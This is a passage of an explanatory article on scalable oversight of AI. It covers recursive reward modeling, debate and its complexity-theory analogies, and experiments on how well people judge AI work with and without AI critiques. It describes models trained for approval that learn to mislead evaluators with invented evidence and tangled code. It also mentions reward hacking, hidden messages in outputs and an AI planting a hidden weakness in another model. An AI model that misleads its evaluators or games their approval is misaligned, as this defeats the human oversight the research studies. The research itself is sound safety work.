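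An experiment in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) gives some support to the remedy when explanations are sincere. In it, 32 graduates answered multiple-choice questions from Chinese examinations. On school mathematics, people who answered alone were right 66% of the time, and people who first read two other participants' worked solutions were right 82.5% of the time. Both tasks took about 14.6 minutes per question, so evaluation was easier in that people did it more accurately, but it took just as long. Part of the gain came from having more people work on each question. A majority vote among five people answering alone, which takes more work in total than two solutions and one critique, was right 82% of the time.

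The results were less clear when AI models wrote the solutions. On a difficult English test, participants were right 34% of the time alone and 67% after reading two solutions by the larger of two models. But that model's own answers were right 66% of the time, so the participants improved on it by only about one question in 64. On harder mathematics questions, they beat the same model by 5.5 percentage points. The models were not instructed to deceive anyone, so the experiment could not show how well people detect deliberately misleading explanations.

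In the comments on *New safety research agenda* (Vika, 2018), a forum post announcing the 2018 paper, Wei Dai raised the more basic objection that people judge reliably only in circumstances like those they are used to. A very capable agent might change a user's surroundings so much that the user's judgments stop making sense, and the paper's section on reward hacking did not mention this. Leike replied that the problem was "obviously important" but outside the paper's scope, which was how to align one agent with one user. Dai doubted that the two problems could be separated. Calling an agent aligned with a user means little if the agent is maximising the user's approval and that approval has become arbitrary.

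### Recursive reward modeling

The yes-or-no exception concerns relative difficulty. Leike and colleagues also recognised outcomes that are simply too hard for people to evaluate without help, however hard they are to produce:

- machine code, because it is extremely technical
- a corporate network or a folded protein, because it is highly complex
- the internal activations of a neural network, because there are so many of them
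- a new gene introduced into an ecosystem, because its effects appear late
- anything else that people are unfamiliar with

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* proposed recursive reward modeling for tasks that users struggle to evaluate alone. The user trains a first agent, A₁, with ordinary feedback on a task simple enough to judge without help. A₁ then helps the user evaluate a second agent, A₂, which is learning a harder task. A₂ helps with A₃, and so on. The helping agent might summarise large amounts of data, interpret the new agent's internal activations or solve a smaller problem set by the user. Developers might train all the agents together, and the agents might be copies of one network.

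Their main example is an agent that writes fantasy novels. If reading a novel takes ten hours, making as many comparisons as the backflip needed would take 18,000 hours, or about nine years of full-time work. Recursive reward modeling would avoid most of this reading:

1. The user trains assistants on narrower tasks, such as summarising the plot, checking spelling and grammar, describing how the characters develop and assessing the flow of the prose.
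2. The writing agent produces novels, and the assistants report on them.
3. The user judges the novels with the help of the reports.
4. A reward model learns to predict these judgments, and the writing agent trains on its scores.

Leike and colleagues argued that each of the assistants' tasks is simpler than writing a novel, because it concerns one aspect of the book and requires much less text. Most educated people could do these tasks. But even a simple task can be slow to check, because only someone who knows all 500 pages of a novel can tell whether a plot summary is faithful. The user could train the assistant on short stories and hope the skill carries over to novels, or add another layer of assistants that summarise single chapters.

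In the Future of Life Institute interview, Leike described how such layers would work for an agent that designs computer chips. Even an expert could not understand the complete design, but the user knows which properties matter, such as the chip's speed and how hot it gets. One assistant writes a report on the heat. If that report is also too hard to judge, the user keeps splitting its evaluation into smaller tasks until a person can judge each one directly. Training starts with those tasks and works upwards. Finally, a single model learns to predict the verdict of the whole tree of people and assistants, and its predictions become the reward for the chip-designing agent.

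The approach therefore depends on the bottom level, where people judge without help. Leike doubted that moral philosophy has such a level. A user could check whether a book on the subject is novel and interesting, but Leike did not know how to evaluate whether it had changed the reader's values in the right direction. Delayed effects are similarly hard to evaluate. An assistant can help a user evaluate machine code by making it more readable, but to help evaluate a new gene it has to predict what will happen to the ecosystem, and the user may have to wait years to learn whether it predicts well.

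The yes-or-no exception also applies here, because "Is this work good?" is a yes-or-no question. If an assistant returns only a verdict, checking the verdict is as hard as judging the work. The slides for a conference talk, *Scalable agent alignment* (Leike, 2019), illustrate the idea with this kind of assistant, showing a checklist with items such as "Novel" and "Proofs correct", most of them marked "yes". A slide has to simplify, and the summaries in the novel example give the user more to work with. Leike gave a better illustration in the 2018 comments under Vika's post. One agent proposes a plan, another names its largest weakness, and the user decides whether the weakness is real and how serious it is. The user can examine what the assistant contributes, and Leike acknowledged the similarity to debate.

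### Leaving something out

Recursive reward modeling requires a complete list of what to evaluate. Leike and colleagues warned that if the user forgets an aspect of the task, the new agent might push that aspect in an arbitrary direction. In their example of evaluating a novel, the assistants report on plot, language, characters and prose. None of them would detect a reworded copy of an existing novel, the case that Taylor and colleagues had described two years earlier. Leike and colleagues ended their list with "and so on", so a user who thought of plagiarism could add an assistant to look for it, but that assistant would still face the original difficulty of finding the right book to compare.

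Even with a complete list, checking each item separately can miss problems that involve more than one item. Suppose one assistant measures the chip's speed at full power and another measures its heat at half power. Both reports are accurate, but the user approves a chip that overheats at its advertised speed.

Leike and colleagues also hoped to apply their method to this problem, with one agent proposing how to divide up an evaluation and another pointing out what the proposal omits. They also suggested judging the division by its eventual real-world results. The critic would help when an omission is obvious once mentioned, but the user could not tell if both agents had overlooked something. In the 2019 interview, Leike expected human experts to divide up evaluations themselves at first. That might work for trees three to five levels deep, but eventually the tasks would be so far beyond people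 that they would not know how.

### Whether errors accumulate

The other condition is that mistakes do not grow from one level to the next. Leike and colleagues left this question open. A year later, Leike said that the next level up could be less accurate because its training signal is slightly off, and that the team had not done much work on this.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) models a chain in which weaker systems oversee stronger ones and every step has to succeed. The simplest calculation treats each step as a separate test, so the chance that the whole chain succeeds is the product of the chances at each step. If each of five steps is 95% reliable, the chain succeeds about 77% of the time (0.95⁵). If each is 99% reliable, it succeeds about 95% of the time.

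Engels and colleagues cautioned that real steps may depend on each other, which could make errors either compound or shrink. The difference is large. In an invented example, people's mistakes give the first agent an error rate of 1%, and each later level adds one percentage point of its own and inherits some of the error from the level below.

| Inherited error | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 5 | Level 8 |
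|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinks by half | 1% | 1.75% | 1.94% | 1.99% |
| Stays the same | 1% | 3% | 5% | 8% |
| Grows by half | 1% | 4.75% | 13.2% | 49.3% |

If inherited error shrinks by half at each level, the total never reaches 2%, however many levels there are. Leike and colleagues suggested that if error accumulation is bounded in this way, and reward modeling works at each step, one could argue by induction that the whole hierarchy is aligned, by showing that the first level is sound and that each sound level produces another. In the other two cases, the argument fails, even though each level may look only slightly worse than the one before.

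The agenda proposed reducing errors by using several agents instead of one and by training agents to find and counteract mistakes. If three assistants are each right 95% of the time, the majority is right about 99.3% of the time when their mistakes are independent, but only 95% of the time when they all make the same mistakes. Copies of one network, or assistants trained on the judgments of the same users, are likely to share many mistakes. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a model and the judge that scores it may adapt to the same errors, which can accumulate until the judge labels every answer correct. The survey concludes that recursive evaluation needs evidence independent of both the model and the judge.

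Wen and colleagues tested several levels of evaluation directly. Some participants critiqued pairs of solutions, others judged pairs of those critiques, and a third group judged the critiques of critiques. On school mathematics, accuracy rose from 82.5% to 90.6% and then to 93.8%, though the last increase was only two more correct answers out of 64. When AI models wrote both the solutions and the lower-level critiques, the third level of human judgment was less accurate than the second in three of four comparisons. These differences are too small to show that errors accumulate, but they give little reason to expect that adding levels will keep improving accuracy. Participants at every level also saw the original question and all the earlier material, whereas users of recursive reward modeling are supposed to rely on assistants for details they cannot check.

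### How firmly the claim was made

Leike and colleagues did not guarantee success, and they explicitly asked readers not to treat the paper as a plan that would achieve alignment if carried out. They wanted to identify the research questions that would show whether reward modeling can scale. They also set aside the question of whose preferences an agent should follow. The approach depended on Assumption 2, which they supported with intuition and an analogy with complexity theory but did not test.

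Leike simplified the assumption when presenting it to audiences. The 2019 slides first state it almost as the paper does, including the words "for many tasks", and the next slide shortens it to "Evaluation is easier than behavior". Neither slide includes the exception for yes-or-no questions, although a later one states that some tasks are hard to evaluate. In the Future of Life Institute interview that December, Leike called the short version the central claim of reward modeling and illustrated it with the backflip, a task that fits it unusually well.

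Leike was more cautious about the recursive part, which was still "only in the idea stage". Testing it required a task too difficult for people to evaluate directly but easy enough for the AI systems of the time, and few tasks met both conditions. An amateur could, for example, judge whether a chess position is checkmate while an assistant colours the squares under threat. Leike thought this could show how training copes with occasional wrong judgments, but that simpler experiments could too. The evidence is still limited, and the review *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) considers it premature to rank recursive reward modeling against debate for agents in practical use.

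## What the complexity analogies show

Both 2018 papers supported their proposals with an analogy to computational complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory it takes to solve problems. The theory precisely defines what it means to solve a problem and to check a solution, and most researchers believe checking is far easier for many problems. Irving and colleagues introduced the analogy to show how much a weak judge could learn from a debate. Leike and colleagues then used it as evidence for Assumption 2.

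### The ladder from P to PSPACE

Complexity theorists roughly define a procedure as "fast" if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size, n. Doubling the input multiplies the work by eight for a procedure that takes n³ steps, while adding just one item doubles the work for a procedure that takes 2ⁿ steps, which is not polynomial.

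Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time procedure, H, which reads a statement and returns 1 for true or 0 for false. They gave the AI systems unlimited computing power, so that only the judge's weakness could limit the answers. The yes-or-no questions that a polynomial-time procedure can answer without help make up the class P.

H can settle more questions if somebody else proposes a solution. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Given a list of 300 names, a computer has to check only 44,850 pairs. Without the list, nobody knows a method much faster than trying every group of 300. The list is a witness, a piece of evidence that lets a fast procedure confirm that the answer is yes. The class NP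 contains the questions whose yes answers all have such witnesses. In symbols, the answer to a question q is yes if ∃x. H(q, x), which means that H returns 1 for some witness x.

Debate adds an opponent's reply. In the vacation debate, if H can tell which of two destinations is better, Alice's choice has to survive every alternative that Bob could name. The formula becomes ∃x ∀y. H(q, x, y), where ∀y means "for every y". Each further move adds another "there is" or "for every". Irving and colleagues matched the steps of this ladder with ways of training AI systems:

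| What H does | Formula | Class | Training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers alone | H(q) | P | Supervised learning |
| Checks one proposal | ∃x. H(q, x) | NP | Reinforcement learning |
| Judges a proposal and a reply | ∃x ∀y. H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P | Games with two rounds |
| Judges a long exchange | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) | PSPACE | Games with a variable number of rounds |

Debates with a fixed number of moves correspond to levels of the polynomial hierarchy, such as Σ₂P. If the number of moves can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate reaches PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One such problem is perfect play in a version of Go with a limit on the number of turns.

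Most complexity theorists believe these classes are all different. If P equaled NP, the whole polynomial hierarchy would collapse to P. A fast algorithm could then answer, without debaters, any question that a debate with a fixed number of moves can settle.

### Theorem 1 and a debate about primes

Theorem 1 of the debate paper is that any problem in PSPACE can be solved by optimal play in a debate with polynomially many moves and a polynomial-time judge chosen for that problem. The two-sentence proof uses the textbook result that every problem in PSPACE is equivalent to a formula of alternating "there is" and "for every" moves, with a fast check at the end. Of the two debaters, Alice has a winning strategy if the formula is true, and Bob has one if it is false.

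The proof of the textbook result repeatedly cuts a long computation in half. Suppose 100 bits describe everything that affects a program's next step. The program has at most 2¹⁰⁰ different states, so if it runs for more than 2¹⁰⁰ steps it must be repeating itself. Alice claims that it reaches the answer "yes" after 2¹⁰⁰ steps. Nobody could read a record of the whole run, so Alice gives the program's state at the halfway point. Bob chooses the half he disputes, and Alice gives the state at the middle of that half. After 100 rounds they disagree about a single step, which H can check. Alice's moves correspond to "there is a midpoint" and Bob's to "for every half".

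Irving and colleagues gave counting primes as an example. There are six primes below 16: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Suppose Alice claims there are seven. She has to say how many are below 8 and how many are from 8 to 15, and Bob picks the half where her count is wrong.

| Disputed range | Alice's count | True count | Alice's counts for the two halves | True counts for the two halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
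| [0, 16) | 7 | 6 | 4 and 3 | 4 and 2 |
| [8, 16) | 3 | 2 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 1 |
| [12, 16) | 2 | 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 |
| [14, 16) | 1 | 0 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| 15 | 1 | 0 | | |

Alice's two counts must add up to the number she has just defended, so if that number is false, at least one of the counts must be false too. Bob challenges [8, 16), then [12, 16), then [14, 16) and finally 15. The judge checks Alice's additions and tests one number. Bob wins because 15 is 3 times 5, not a prime. If Alice had said six and given true counts throughout, Bob could not have won.

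A debate about how many numbers below 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) are prime needs only 100 challenges, while the best counting method that Irving and colleagues knew of would take roughly 2⁵⁰ steps, or about a quadrillion.

Unlike the judge, Bob has to know the true counts, for example that there are two primes between 8 and 15, not three. If he challenges a half where Alice's count is correct, she can tell the truth from then on and win. If Bob guesses, he has one chance in 16 of reaching the number 15, and one in 2¹⁰⁰ in the larger debate. Theorem 1 avoids this problem by giving both debaters unlimited computing power. Debaters with limited power may face a false claim in which neither can find the error.

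### What the theorem leaves out

Theorem 1 assumes a judge who never makes a mistake. In a slightly changed version of the prime debate, one mistake by the judge leads a debate between strong debaters to the wrong answer every time. Suppose the debate covers the numbers below 128, which include 31 primes. The judge wrongly believes that 91 (7 times 13) is prime but is right about the other 127 numbers, or 99.2% of the total. If Alice claims 32 primes and counts 91 among them, every challenge ends either at a true count or at 91, so she wins. If she gives the true total of 31, Bob leads the debate to 91 and wins.

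Someone applying the theorem can also choose a judge to suit the problem. Developers who use debate with human judges must largely accept human judgment as it is, although they can train the judges and write their instructions.

A polynomial number of moves may also be far too many for people. If a debate requires n² moves for a question of n characters, a 1,000-character question requires a million moves. Irving and colleagues showed how a debater could defend answering "I don't know" when the debate is too short to settle the question. In a debate limited to 100 moves about who wins a board game, Alice could claim that the game will last longer than that. Bob then tries to win the game quickly while Alice tries to prolong it, and her claim was wrong if he wins within 100 moves.

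Irving and colleagues wrote that their complexity arguments "are analogies only" and that they did not expect practical machine learning to solve everything in PSPACE. They wanted to show that, at least in theory, the judge need not limit the system. They listed richer theoretical models as future work.

### What a proof that P ≠ NP would establish

Leike and colleagues compared reward modeling to the complexity class NP, since the agent proposes a behaviour and the user checks it. They took the widespread belief that P and NP are different as support for Assumption 2.

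Nobody has yet proved that P ≠ NP. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart. Complexity theorists had considered that problem a "warmup" for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s (Aaronson, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, 2026). The result is that no polynomial number of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent of a matrix (Computational Complexity, *VP ≠ VNP*, 2026). It does not settle P versus NP, and on December 3 Fortnow wrote on Computational Complexity that there were still no good approaches to that problem.

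A proof that P ≠ NP would be weaker evidence for Assumption 2 than it might seem, because P ≠ NP is a statement about worst cases. It means that for some problems in NP, no polynomial-time procedure solves every instance. A procedure could still be fast on all the instances people care about. Fortnow points out that P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow for anyone to use, or the classes could differ while existing software handles the useful cases well. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow wrote that, apart from breaking codes, examples of practical problems that still require P = NP were running out.

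Even a proof that checking is easier than solving would not show how much easier it is. 3-SAT, for example, is the problem of setting n variables to true or false so that every condition in a list holds, where each condition involves three variables. Checking a proposed setting is quick. Many researchers had assumed that finding one takes at least 2 to the power cn steps in the worst case, for some constant c above zero. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that OpenAI proved this assumption false in October 2026. The new algorithm's exponent grows in proportion to n log log n / √(log n), which is slightly slower than n. This narrowed the gap between checking and the best known way of solving, but the gap is still far larger than polynomial.

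A more serious difficulty is that NP contains, by definition, only problems whose yes answers are easy to check. A proof that P ≠ NP would establish that some of these problems are hard to solve, but not how many of the tasks people want done belong to NP. The checking procedure also never accepts a false witness, even one designed to fool it, which is a guarantee that people evaluating essays or business plans cannot offer.

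Leike added in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that most of these formal problems are also easier to check than to solve with the algorithms people have tried. This is better evidence than the worst-case conjecture, but it comes from the same selected group of problems. Leike also observed that any sport worth watching is easier to judge than to play well, because the audience must be able to tell who is winning. This example has a similar weakness. People chose to watch those sports partly because they can tell who is winning, but they can't choose the problems of AI alignment on that basis.

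### Why a "no" can be harder to explain than a "yes"

The reward modeling paper's example of an NP problem is the Hamiltonian cycle, a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once before returning to the start. Suppose the network is a map of 20 towns and the roads between them. A person can check a proposed trip in a minute or two by confirming that every town appears once and that a road joins each town to the next. Finding a trip can be much harder, because there are about 61 quadrillion possible round trips through 20 towns. Cleverer methods avoid trying them all, but the known ones still take exponential time in the worst case. OpenAI's algorithm for 3-SAT has not changed this for the closely related travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip. The best methods still take about 2ⁿ steps for n towns.

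Now suppose no such trip exists. On some maps this is easy to show. If a town has only one road, for example, nobody can enter and leave it without using that road twice. But nobody has found a kind of short witness that works for every map without a round trip. The class coNP consists of the problems whose "no" answers always have short witnesses. The Hamiltonian cycle problem is NP-complete, meaning that every problem in NP reduces to it, so if all of its "no" answers had short witnesses, NP and coNP would be the same class. Most complexity theorists doubt that they are.

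This limits the remedy Leike and colleagues proposed for yes-or-no questions, which was to ask for an explanation along with the answer. A system that answers "yes" can supply the trip, but one that answers "no" may have nothing better to supply than the record of an enormous search. Answering many safety questions similarly requires showing that something is absent, such as a hidden message in a plan or an input that makes a program fail.

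*A Note on the Hardness of Verifying and Generating Reductions* (2026) analyses one such task, writing a program that translates each instance of one problem into an instance of another with the same yes-or-no answer. Checking that a given program does this correctly for every input of a certain length is coNP-complete, even when simple circuits define both problems. Deciding whether any correct program of limited size exists belongs to a higher level of the polynomial hierarchy. Evaluation is therefore probably easier than generation, as the premise predicts, but probably still too hard to do in general. Without limits on the length of the inputs, no procedure can decide in every case whether a correct translation exists.

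In theory, debate handles this problem better. Alice says that the map has no round trip, and Bob tries to name one. If Bob had unlimited computing power, he would find any trip that existed, so his failure would prove Alice right. An ordinary AI system could miss a trip, so how much its failure supports Alice's claim depends on how thoroughly it searched.

### Mathematical statements without bounds

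Leike and colleagues also applied the analogy to recursive reward modeling. In their comparison, agent A₂ proposes a behaviour x, agent A₁ responds with some assistance y, and the user evaluates x with the help of y. This corresponds to a formula with two alternating quantifiers, the "there is" and "for every" of the ladder, and each further level of assistants adds another quantifier. The comparison suits an assistant that looks for flaws better than one that writes a plot summary, because ∀y means that the proposal must survive every response.

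Leike and colleagues observed that basically every formal statement mathematicians care about needs only a finite number of alternating quantifiers. They took this to suggest that recursive reward modeling can cover a very general range of tasks.

When Leike and colleagues compared reward modeling with NP, they required polynomially bounded quantifiers, meaning that every x and y must be short enough for a fast procedure to read. But quantifiers in mathematics are usually unbounded. For example, the statement that there are infinitely many primes has the form "for every n, there is a prime p greater than n". If an opponent picks n = 10, a debater can reply with 11, and a judge can check that. But n can be as large as the opponent likes, and no finite number of these exchanges covers every n.

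A single unbounded quantifier can make a problem unsolvable by any computer. An example is the problem of deciding whether there is a number of steps, t, after which a given program halts. Anyone can test a proposed value of t by running the program for that many steps, although t may be too large for this to be practical. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide for every program whether such a t exists. If t is limited to a million steps, a computer can find the answer by running the program for that long.

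Mathematicians handle infinite ranges by writing proofs. A proof is finite even when its theorem covers every number, and a computer can check a fully formal proof step by step. The question "Does this statement have a formal proof of at most this length?" is in NP if the time allowed for checking grows with the length of the proof. Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity that P = NP would in theory make it possible to find any proof that is not too long. Mathematics therefore supports Assumption 2 when a proof is short enough to check. The number of quantifiers in a theorem tells us little about whether it has such a proof.

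### A program that halts

In 2022, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that P ≠ NP supports only the modest claim that evaluation is easier than generation among problems where evaluation is easy. He also gave the counterexample that it is easy to generate a program that halts, such as one that prints a word and stops, but no general procedure can evaluate whether a given program halts.

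One reply was that the example compares two different tasks. In P versus NP, generation means solving a problem set by someone else, whereas someone writing a halting program chooses which program to write. If both sides face the same yes-or-no question, checking an answer need not be harder than finding one, because the checker can ignore any evidence and use the solver's method. For the same reason, every problem in P is also in NP.

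Another reply compared the task with making a pile of sand more than six inches tall. If a worker makes a 12-inch pile, the customer can see that it is tall enough. If the pile is 6.0000001 inches tall, the customer would need a very precise instrument to check it, but could ask for more sand instead. Similarly, someone who wants a program that halts can reject any program that does not obviously halt. Many websites apply this principle by letting users format comments with a few simple symbols but not with raw HTML, because it is hard to confirm that arbitrary HTML is harmless.

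A related reply was that Turing's theorem rules out only a method that works for every program. An evaluator has to judge just the programs it is given, and many of those are easy to judge.

Wentworth answered that evaluation is likely to be harder than generation when there is an adversary. The evaluator's method must then work on any input, because the adversary can look for inputs where it fails. Rejecting unclear cases gives less protection than it seems to, since an adversary would look for work that appears clearly correct but isn't. In *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike similarly conceded that inputs designed to deceive may be much harder to evaluate than ordinary ones. Leike's example was an AI system that plants a hidden weakness in another model by manipulating only the random numbers used to train it. A reviewer who did not know this was possible would miss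 the flaw in the training code.

Wentworth's critic replied that someone else could point out the trick. Finding a security flaw in a large program may be extremely hard, but it is usually easy to check a specific, correct claim about where the flaw is. This is essentially the case for debate. Wentworth doubted that the shortage of known counterexamples meant much, because people would fail to notice the flaws that are hardest to recognise. The critic suggested looking at software, where an attacker can settle a dispute about a vulnerability by using it to break in.

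The halting example does not refute the premise when the producer wants to make the work easy to check. It is more relevant to training, which can reward outputs that exploit an evaluator's mistakes even if no system intends to deceive anyone. An evaluator can reduce this risk by rejecting everything unclear, but this also rejects good work whose merits are hard to see, such as AlphaGo's Move 37.

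### Things that are easier to make than to recognise

Evaluation can be harder than generation even for tasks that don't involve undecidable problems. Leike acknowledges in a 2022 post that writing your own signature is easier than judging whether a given squiggle is your signature. Signing takes a second or two, while a bank clerk has to compare the signature with earlier samples and may still miss a good forgery.

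Leike's other examples are encrypted and hashed pictures of dogs. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, and its designers try to make it practically impossible to work backwards from the string. A computer can hash a picture of a dog in a fraction of a second, but an evaluator who receives only the string would have to find a picture of a dog that produces it. Encryption creates the same difficulty for anyone without the key. Cryptography relies on such differences in difficulty holding for typical messages. A code that was hard to break only in rare worst cases would be useless, so a proof of P ≠ NP would not guarantee secure codes.

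These tasks become easy to evaluate if the producer provides the right witness. Given the original picture, the evaluator can look at the dog, hash the file and compare the two strings. Asking for an explanation works well when the producer wants the evaluator to recognise the object. It fails when the producer wants to hide something, as in Taylor and colleagues' example of secret messages inside pictures of cats, because the producer can withhold the key.

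### Choosing a refrigerator

Many everyday tasks do not fit into any complexity class, because nobody can state exactly what counts as a correct answer. In the comments under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth gave the example of choosing the refrigerator that best serves one's long-term values. To put this problem in NP, the buyer would need a procedure that returns 1 for the right refrigerator and 0 for the others, and Wentworth had no idea how to write one. A formal proof that a certain refrigerator is best would not help either, because it would rest on assumptions about the buyer's values that the buyer might not be able to verify.

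In Wentworth's other examples, the goal is clear, but people lack information or a usable specification. Suppose 100 workers each make one part of an expensive product that fails if any part is faulty. When it fails, a worker may be unable to tell whose part was to blame. A customer who pays for code could in principle write a formal description of what it should do and have software check the code against it. In practice, Wentworth argued, writing the description can take as much work as writing the code.

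Another commenter agreed that choosing a refrigerator is not an NP problem but thought the comparison misleading. Some well-defined problems lie outside NP, as far as anyone knows, because they require too much computation, whereas choosing a refrigerator has no computational definition. If the buyer could write a fast procedure that scored refrigerators correctly, the choice would belong to P, because a computer could score every model in the shop and pick the one with the highest score. Evaluation and generation would then both be easy, whether or not P equals NP.

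Without such a procedure, only experience can show whether the premise holds. In the 2024 post, Wentworth estimated that most household goods have flaws that buyers don't notice but would have paid to avoid. A commenter replied that learning more about popular products had mostly revealed good design choices, and that a buyer with limited time can choose well without finding every possible improvement. Leike's 2022 post partly supports both views. Leike noted that comparing smartphones is much easier than building a better one, but that buyers of nutritional supplements often cannot tell whether a product contains the advertised ingredients, because testing requires expensive laboratory equipment.

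## Human evaluators with and without AI critiques

Experiments since 2018 have tested how well people judge the work of AI systems, either alone or with the help of AI-written critiques.

### People judging alone

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people could still tell language models' right answers from their wrong ones after the models were trained to win approval.

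In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to read the argument, consult the passage and decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a problem, and they could run their own tests on it.

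The reading task has only two possible answers, so it falls under Assumption 2's exception for yes-or-no questions. The model's argument is the kind of explanation that Leike and colleagues proposed as a remedy. Programming is closer to the tasks they had in mind, because the number of possible programs is enormous.

Training used automatic rewards in place of human approval. In the reading task, one reward model was trained on human judgments of similar arguments, and another on general preferences between chatbot replies. In the programming task, a program was rewarded if it passed the two simplest tests for the problem, because students in a pilot study had written only two or three simple tests per program. People then judged 250 outputs from before training and 250 from after.

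| Task and reward | Rise in approval | People's error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' true accuracy barely changed. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions do not explain the rise. A lack of effort does not explain it either, since the students spent slightly longer on the later programs.

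After training, the reading model's invented evidence was more convincing and its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent. Before training, its arguments sometimes switched from one answer to the other partway through. The programming model wrote more tangled code after training, which led the students to rely on their tests. In one case, the program from after training passed every test the student wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, while the program from before training failed the student's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set.

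The evaluators did not write the programs, so the experiment does not show whether judging was easier than programming. Judging may well have been easier, but the evaluators could not do it reliably in ten minutes.

### A flaw in the training setup

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training code for the reading experiment cut each story to less than a tenth of the usual length. When they had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened stories, it judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened ones contained too little information to answer the question. The reward models received none of the story. The language model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward models could favour only arguments that sounded right.

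Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, this time giving both models the full story. They also used a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the other changes but no longer gave both models the full story, accuracy stayed close to chance.

The original study's first author told Chandna and colleagues that the reward model had no access to the story because human judges in earlier experiments had not had the full story either. They replied that those judges had other information to help them check an argument.

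They did not repeat the human evaluations or the programming experiment. The code for the programming experiment had a milder version of the same fault, cutting off roughly a third of the problem descriptions. It also limited programs to 384 tokens (words or parts of words), which may have encouraged dense code. The original results still show that real people can become worse at judging a model after the model is trained, but they are much weaker evidence that ordinary training has this effect, or that the effect would be as large.

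Chandna and colleagues also found that about 35% of the programming model's solutions were correct before it was trained, so someone who rejected every one would have been right about 65% of the time. The students did only slightly better, judging these solutions correctly 69% of the time. Their accuracy fell to 54% on solutions the model produced after training.

### Why selecting for approval makes evaluation harder

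An evaluator can do well on a model's ordinary outputs and badly on outputs that training has selected for winning approval. In a hypothetical example, an evaluator accepts every correct answer and notices the flaws in 70% of flawed answers, but always misses them in the other 30%. The evaluator judges 1,000 answers on a task the model does fairly well and 1,000 on a task the model does badly.

| | Easier task | Harder task |
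|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 500 | 50 |
| Answers with a flaw the evaluator notices | 350 | 665 |
| Answers with a flaw the evaluator misses | 150 | 285 |
| Evaluator's accuracy on all answers | 85% | 71.5% |
| Evaluator's accuracy on the accepted answers | 77% | 15% |

Training makes answers like the accepted ones more common, which removes the flaws the evaluator notices and leaves the rest. On the easier task, most accepted answers are correct, so training mainly rewards good work. On the harder task, convincing wrong answers outnumber correct ones by almost six to one, so training mainly rewards the wrong ones. The evaluator is equally good at noticing flaws in both tasks, and the difference comes from how often the model can produce a correct answer.

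This may explain why the two reading experiments had opposite results. A model with the full story could earn approval by answering correctly, while a model that could not see most of the story had little to gain from trying to be right. When Wen, Zhong and colleagues rewarded actual rather than apparent correctness in a further test, accuracy improved and the share of wrong outputs that people accepted rose much less.

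Detectors built to catch deliberate deception may miss wrong outputs that training has favored because evaluators approve of them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested a detector that uses a model's internal activations. It identified bad programs almost perfectly when they came from a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but did little better than guessing on programs from the team's own model.

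### Critiques of summaries

AI systems can help people find flaws they would otherwise miss by writing critiques. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) tested this at OpenAI in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, as a first step towards recursive reward modeling. They trained models on human examples to summarise one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, and to critique such summaries.

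The evaluators had to list as many flaws in a summary as they could find. Some worked alone, while others also saw up to eight critiques written by the model, which they could use, edit or ignore. The summaries came from the model, from people doing their best, and from people who deliberately planted a subtle flaw.

People given AI critiques found about 50% more flaws. They found at least one flaw in 78% of the model's summaries, compared with 54% for people working alone. Most of the additional flaws were minor, often something the summary had left out, but people also found more serious ones.

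The planted flaws provide a better test than the number of criticisms, which could rise because people accept bad suggestions. The writers of the misleading summaries knew which flaws the evaluators should find. Evaluators found them 27% of the time when working alone and 45% of the time with AI help. The writers considered about the same share of criticisms valid in both groups, 73% without help and 71% with it. AI help therefore improved evaluation, but the evaluators still missed more than half of the planted flaws.

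The task was not very hard for people, who needed up to ten minutes for it and saved no time with AI help. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike, a co-author of the study, called the result surprisingly strong for a task people could already do. Leike also suggested that the evaluators might not have been very careful, which could explain the result. If so, the critiques mostly pointed out problems that the evaluators could have found themselves with more care, and the result is weaker evidence about tasks beyond their ability.

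### Recognising a flaw and explaining it

A model that recognises a bad answer may still be unable to explain to a person what is wrong with it. Saunders and colleagues therefore compared three abilities of the same model: generating an answer, discriminating (judging whether an answer has a flaw) and critiquing (describing the flaw). They measured each by the quality of the answers it produces:

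- For generation, they took the average quality of a single answer.
- For discrimination, the model wrote two answers and they kept the one it judged less likely to be flawed.
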